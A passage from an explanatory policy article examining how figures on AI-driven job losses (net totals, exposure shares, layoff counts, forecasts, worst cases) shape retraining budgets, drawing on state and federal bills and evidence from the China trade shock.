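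California's law will produce the first regular official count, because the state must publish a summary every quarter. But the law leaves the penalties and the size thresholds for notices unchanged, as the law firm Littler explains in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so small layoffs will still go uncounted. New York asks whether AI "contributed" to layoffs, while California asks whether AI "caused" them. If an employer closes a call center partly because of a chatbot and partly because of weak sales, AI contributed to the layoffs, but the employer's lawyers would have to decide whether it caused them. Adding the two states' figures together would therefore produce a total with no clear meaning.

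The unsigned New York bill is better designed. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), it would cover publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees. Each year they would report workers displaced by AI, jobs created because of it, and positions they chose not to refill. This would count job losses and gains separately and capture some of the slower hiring that layoff counts miss. But employers would still have to judge what AI had caused, and they can't easily report junior jobs they never thought of creating. In September, lawmakers were pressing Hochul to act on the bill, the local news site Fingerlakes1.com reported in *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

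The Warner–Hawley bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. In his office's announcement, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), Warner argued that "good policy starts with good data." The Senate sent the bill to the committee on which Sanders sits, according to the official record of the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), and House members introduced their own version in June 2026. The August 2026 edition of the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists only one enacted law, on intimate images posted without consent. Any bill Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

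*How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI, covers six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of their content is about collecting data or training workers. GovAI doubts whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and warns that lawmakers could waste money on job losses that never come or leave workers without support if they do.

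Some of the most promising ideas would measure AI's effect on jobs without asking employers whether AI caused a change. The PREPARE Act, which the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, would add questions about AI to federal surveys and track how workers move between affected jobs. At the July hearing, Palagashvili suggested adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file, which would show changes in the mix of jobs inside a workplace. She also wanted to link firms' survey answers about AI to their hiring and pay. Denmark's central bank did much the same when it found, without asking employers about the cause, that small firms using AI had hired less.

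## Which framings lead to policies that do not fit the risk?

Governments can spend too much or too little on job losses from AI, or spend the right amount on the wrong people. Which mistake they make may depend on whether they start from a net total, an exposure percentage, a count of layoffs, a central forecast or a worst case. The best evidence comes from trade with China, which brought heavy local losses despite modest national totals, and US aid reached few of the workers who needed it. The evidence for AI is much thinner because most of the policies are still proposals.

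### One economy, five retraining budgets

Suppose an economy has 160 million workers, and researchers class 64 million of them as exposed to AI. The most likely outcome over five years is that AI displaces 3 million workers and creates 5 million jobs, a net gain of 2 million. There is also a 10% chance that AI improves much faster and displaces 30 million workers while creating only 5 million jobs. So far, employers have blamed AI for 150,000 layoffs. The government wants to offer retraining that costs $10,000 per worker.

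| Figure the government uses | People to retrain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of workers exposed | 64 million | $640 billion |
| Worst case | 30 million | $300 billion |
| Most likely displacement | 3 million | $30 billion |
| Layoffs attributed to AI | 150,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Net gain of 2 million | None | Nothing |

Pell Grants, the main federal grants for lower-income US college students, cost about $25 billion a year, according to *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026). The exposure budget would fund them for more than 25 years.

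The worst-case budget treats the 10% chance as a certainty, and the other four ignore it. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

0.9 × 3 million + 0.1 × 30 million = 5.7 million displaced workers,

and a bill of $57 billion, nearly twice the $30 billion. The net total changes sign:

0.9 × 2 million + 0.1 × (5 million − 30 million) = −0.7 million.

A government that paid only for net losses would go from spending nothing to $7 billion. A budget based on exposure would stay at $640 billion, because an exposure score doesn't depend on how likely job losses are.

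Even $57 billion would be the wrong amount in both outcomes. There is a 90% chance that it is $27 billion too much and a 10% chance that it is $243 billion too little. The government would do better to fund retraining for 3 million people now and pass rules that release more money if displacement rises. Most of the extra money shouldn't go to retraining, because 30 million displaced workers could not all move into 5 million new jobs, and many would need income support instead.

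The example assumes that every displaced worker needs retraining and nobody else does. If two-thirds found work without a course, as longer-serving displaced workers did in the latest official survey, the $30 billion would fall to $10 billion. But young people who can't find a first job don't count as displaced, and they may need the training most.

The example also assumes that retraining works, which is its weakest assumption. Jacobs and Canedy analyzed about 23 million records of people who used the main US job-support program between 2017 and 2023. Only about 5% received any retraining. About 27% of participants went back to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Apprenticeships had the best results, though people who get them may differ from those who don't. The researchers count a move out of routine work as a success, but they warn that it may leave the worker more exposed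 to AI.

### Trade with China

Autor, Dorn and colleagues recall in *Places versus people* (2025) that before Chinese imports surged, economists expected trade with low-wage countries to have only modest effects on American workers. Those economists assumed that workers would move to other industries or regions, which would spread the losses thinly.

In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) estimated how Chinese imports affected US manufacturing jobs by comparing 722 commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries and the growth of Chinese imports in each industry. American demand could also have driven those imports, so they used China's sales to other rich countries to isolate the part that came from China's own growth. Import competition explained about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing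 employment between 1990 and 2007.

Losses were much heavier in some places than in others. For every $1,000 of extra Chinese imports per worker, an area's annual wage income fell by $549 per working-age adult, while government payments rose by $58 per resident. If two-thirds of residents are of working age, that is $87 per working-age adult, about a sixth of the lost wages. Only 23 cents of the $58 came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for people who lose their jobs to imports, while disability benefits rose by $8.40 per resident.

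Later researchers disagree about whether the country lost jobs overall. Feenstra, Ma and Xu (2019), in *US exports and employment*, also counted the jobs that growing exports created. They found a net gain of 379,000 jobs between 1991 and 2011 when they analyzed the data by industry, but a net loss of 68,000 when they analyzed it by commuting zone. Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024), in *The China Shock Revisited*, used confidential Census records and found that new service jobs offset the factory losses on average. About 40% of the manufacturing decline they attributed to China came from workplaces that had switched to activities such as research or wholesale trade and kept some of their staff.

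Bloom and colleagues trace the disagreement to measurement. They used newer industry codes and a different period, and they divided imports by the size of the US market instead of the number of workers. They write that none of these choices is necessarily right or wrong. Their average also combines regions that fared differently. Well-educated areas gained jobs overall, while in much of the Midwest and South the service jobs barely made up for the lost factory jobs.

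Press summaries of research on China and US manufacturing jobs can be as ambiguous as headlines about AI. Fortune (2026) reported that China accounted for 59.3% of US manufacturing job losses between 2001 and 2019, "about 4 million jobs". If 4 million is the total loss, China's share is about 2.4 million, but a reader could easily attribute all 4 million to China.

A town's net job total can look healthy while many of its former factory workers are still out of work, so it can't show who needs help. *Places versus people* followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, the places most exposed to Chinese imports more than recovered the jobs they had lost, but on average the workers who had been exposed did not recover. The new jobs were mostly in lower-paying services and went disproportionately to women, graduates, immigrants and members of minority groups. Many of the original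 factory workers stayed in the area without a job.

Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), from the Washington research organization Equitable Growth. Aid was far too small for losses on this scale. Between 2004 and 2006, Trade Adjustment Assistance covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

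The China case is strong evidence that a good total can accompany serious harm, but weaker evidence that politicians neglected the harm because they were looking at the total. President Kennedy won approval for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 because he expected trade to hurt some workers while the country gained. Strict rules, unstable funding and political bargaining then kept the program small.

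Whether more money would have helped depends on which evaluation of the program is right. Equitable Growth describes a 2012 study that put the program's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, and a 2018 study that found retrained workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The 2018 study has the better method, because it compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient officials with workers whose applications went to strict ones.

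The best argument for using a net total is that it shows whether there are other jobs for displaced workers. Retraining makes much more sense in an economy that adds 2 million jobs than in one that loses 25 million. The net total is also the right figure for a central bank deciding whether to stimulate the whole economy.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The people and places exposed to AI are very different from those hit by Chinese imports. *AI versus the China Shock*, by the Washington think tank EIG, finds that the 5% of workers most exposed to Chinese imports mostly had no education beyond high school, while most workers with at least half of their tasks exposed to AI have a bachelor's degree.

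Education and pay seem to protect people from the worst effects of losing a job. In the industries hit hardest by Chinese imports, low-paid workers lost about 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings over the next 16 years, while the highest-paid third lost almost nothing. AI exposure is also spread more evenly across places than exposure to Chinese imports was. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. A city that loses a few hundred jobs across many offices should cope better than a town that loses its only factory.

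EIG concludes that AI is likely to do less damage than trade with China did. Its argument is good if the change is gradual. But well-paid workers escaped the China shock by moving to similar jobs at other firms, which won't work if AI can do those jobs too. EIG considers a fast, very large shock unlikely, partly because data centers take time to build, but admits that historical comparisons would be useless if one happened. Its measure also covers people who have jobs, whereas the best-documented harm from AI so far is to young people whom employers aren't hiring.

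Job losses spread thinly across the country could also be easier to miss. Fifty offices that each leave two jobs unfilled probably won't attract the reporters and members of Congress that a factory closure does.

### Budgeting by exposure or by layoffs

A government that planned retraining from an exposure percentage would pay to retrain many people who were never going to lose their jobs, 61 million of the 64 million in the example. The closest real case is the Senate staff report that turned task ratings into nearly 100 million lost jobs, but it was used to support new laws, not to set a budget. No government seems to have spent on this scale because of an exposure figure.

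Some official documents present exposure figures well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the share of jobs exposed to AI in advanced economies as 60% and immediately adds that the effects depend on how AI develops, how fast firms adopt it and how institutions respond.

Supporters of exposure measures argue that they give early warning. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) points out that help works better before a layoff notice than after it, and warns that a uniform national program would spend too much in some regions and too little in others. It estimates that 84 of 236 occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area would pass its own threshold for moderate risk by 2026. Passing the threshold doesn't mean that an occupation is losing jobs, but a college planning its 2028 courses has to decide before it knows whether layoffs will follow.

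A count of layoffs attributed to AI can lead policymakers to make the mistake of helping only people who can prove that AI took their job. Trade Adjustment Assistance similarly required workers to show that they had lost their jobs because of imports, and officials rejected all 26 applications in its first six years. Later applicants often waited months or years for a decision. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years, after the Reagan administration took a harder line.

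Proving that AI caused a layoff would probably be harder than proving that imports did, because imports leave customs records. Tying aid to the cause of a layoff can also be unfair. As Equitable Growth points out, a well-paid analyst displaced by AI could receive more help than a low-paid worker laid off for some other reason.

A count of layoffs also misses people whom employers never hire. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70% as much as a human worker, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points, and more of the lost jobs came from layoffs than from reduced hiring. When AI cost the same as a human, there were no layoffs, but unemployment rose by 9.2 points. Unemployment rose less with cheaper AI because it led firms to expand and hire, whereas the more expensive AI only took vacancies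 that people would have filled. A simulation can't show what real firms will do, but this one shows that a great deal of harm can occur without any layoffs.

Layoff counts are still useful because they are quick and identify industries. In November 2026, Andy Challenger noticed that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI for job cuts, Inland News Today reported. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, the most on record for the industry, according to Blumenfeld. AI didn't necessarily cause all of them, but a training agency in a city with many insurers could act on that news well before national statistics showed a change.

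Exposure and layoff data are more useful together. Equitable Growth suggests naming high-risk occupations in advance and making anyone in them automatically eligible for help after losing a job, so nobody would have to prove that AI was responsible. Exposure would determine which occupations are covered, and the cost would depend on how many people in them actually lose their jobs.

### Planning for one forecast

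A central forecast encourages policymakers to create a program of fixed size. In 1974, Congress created a trust fund for Trade Adjustment Assistance that would have grown with the level of imports, but no administration implemented it. The program's funding did not rise automatically when Chinese imports surged a generation later.

It's too early to say whether anyone has made this mistake with AI. So far, economists' central forecasts have been closer to the truth than predictions of mass unemployment. A finance ministry also needs one number for next year's budget, and a properly calculated average already includes the chance of a much larger loss. The problem arises when forecasters publish the most likely outcome and readers take it for the average. In the example, the most likely outcome is 3 million displaced workers and the average is 5.7 million.

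### Worst cases and the cost of overreacting

A worst-case figure can lead governments to slow a useful technology, which could cost more than helping the people it harms. Suppose the 160 million workers produce $30 trillion a year, and AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth. A one-year delay would then lower output by about $150 billion a year, or $50,000 a year for each of the 3 million workers AI is most likely to displace.

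Compensating workers would therefore be much cheaper than delay if the government actually paid, but the history of Trade Adjustment Assistance gives them good reason to doubt that it would. The calculation also leaves out any benefit of more time to prepare, which would matter a great deal if the 30 million scenario came true.

Trade again provides the best evidence of a costly response. Caliendo and Parro, reviewing research on the recent US–China trade war, conclude that it made people worse off, had small effects on employment and failed to reverse the uneven effects of the China shock. The tariffs came after most of the damage. A late restriction on AI could fail in the same way, though an early one might not.

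Some economists argue that firms will automate too much if left alone. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which each firm ignores most of the spending that its layoffs destroy. Suppose ten firms sell to one another's workers, and one lays off a worker earning $50,000, who finds a new job at $30,000. If he used to spend that lost $20,000 equally among the ten firms, his old employer loses $2,000 in sales and the other nine lose $18,000 in total. If automating the job saves the employer $5,000, it will go ahead, even though the firms together lose $20,000 in sales.

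If the man found a better-paid job, the result would reverse and firms would automate too little. The paper argues that this is unlikely, since displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting earnings losses. The model is a reasonable argument for taxing automation or helping workers find good jobs, but a weaker one for stopping AI, partly because lower prices leave customers with more to spend elsewhere and governments can support demand in other ways.

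China may be the country to watch for policies driven by fear. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that concern about displacement has spread from the public to policy experts and apparently to senior officials, who are now also worried about public anxiety. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* reports that an official Communist Party newspaper discussed legislation on AI displacement in November 2025. Public anger has changed Chinese labor rules before. In 2021, regulators ordered delivery platforms to loosen their time limits after a magazine exposed drivers' working conditions the previous year.

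Youth unemployment in China reached 18.9% in August 2025 and was still 16.9% in March 2026, but Lawfare points to weak private hiring and the property slump as well as AI. Officials who blamed only AI could restrict it while young people remained unemployed for other reasons.

Individuals can overreact too. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026, Associated Press) reports that US students are turning away from computer science, and that about 7.1% of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering are unemployed. That rate is high for graduates, and philosophy and art history majors are now more likely to have a job. But it partly reflects the huge number of students who enrolled during the coding boom. Colleges say most of their graduates find work, increasingly at smaller companies that want help with AI.

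If 100 graduates are competing for 93 jobs and hiring holds steady, a 10% fall in the number of graduates turns a surplus of graduates into a shortage. A headline about half of entry-level jobs disappearing won't help a student judge whether hiring will hold steady.

The main argument for considering worst cases is that unlikely disasters can deserve preparation. Rules that expand unemployment benefits automatically cost little unless the disaster happens, so it makes sense to write them even for a 10% chance. A ban or a long delay is expensive whether or not the disaster happens, so it needs much stronger evidence. Underreacting can also lose votes. Equitable Growth describes a study of the 2004 US election that found voters punished the president's party more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses. They punished it even more where officials had denied a larger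 share of applications for aid.

### What a better figure would contain

A better figure would give gross losses beside gains, a denominator, the people affected, a range, and the conditions under which the larger losses would happen. Suppose forecasters in the example also expect most of the losses to fall on office support staff, and think 2 to 5 million is the likely range. They could write:

"Over the next five years, AI will probably displace about 3 million of the country's 160 million workers, or 2%, with a likely range of 2 to 5 million. Most of those displaced will be office support staff. Employers will probably create about 5 million jobs because of AI, many of which will go to people who were not displaced. There is a one-in-ten chance that AI will improve much faster and displace about 30 million workers, or 19%."

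A finance ministry could use this statement to set a budget of $20–50 billion and to justify planning for something much larger. A college could use it to identify which students to warn. The statement is too long for a headline, but "AI likely to displace one worker in 50 within five years" would keep the gross loss, the denominator and the period, and the rest could go in the opening paragraph.

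The evidence that such reporting improves judgment is encouraging but incomplete. In the British trials on economic growth, people who saw ranges judged the uncertainty more accurately and trusted the statistics no less. But those trials covered official estimates with fairly narrow ranges, not forecasts in which the worst outcome is ten times the most likely one. Extra numbers can also confuse people, as the percentages for each industry probably did in the Chinese experiments on AI unemployment. People may not react neutrally even when they see gains and losses together, since the balanced political statement about automation still raised demand for government intervention.

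No published experiment seems to have tested a complete statement like this one on the people who set budgets. Researchers could do so without much difficulty by randomly giving officials the net total, the exposure percentage or the full statement for an invented economy, then asking how much they would spend and on whom. Because they would know how many workers lose their jobs in that economy, the researchers could measure how far each group's budget was from what those workers needed.
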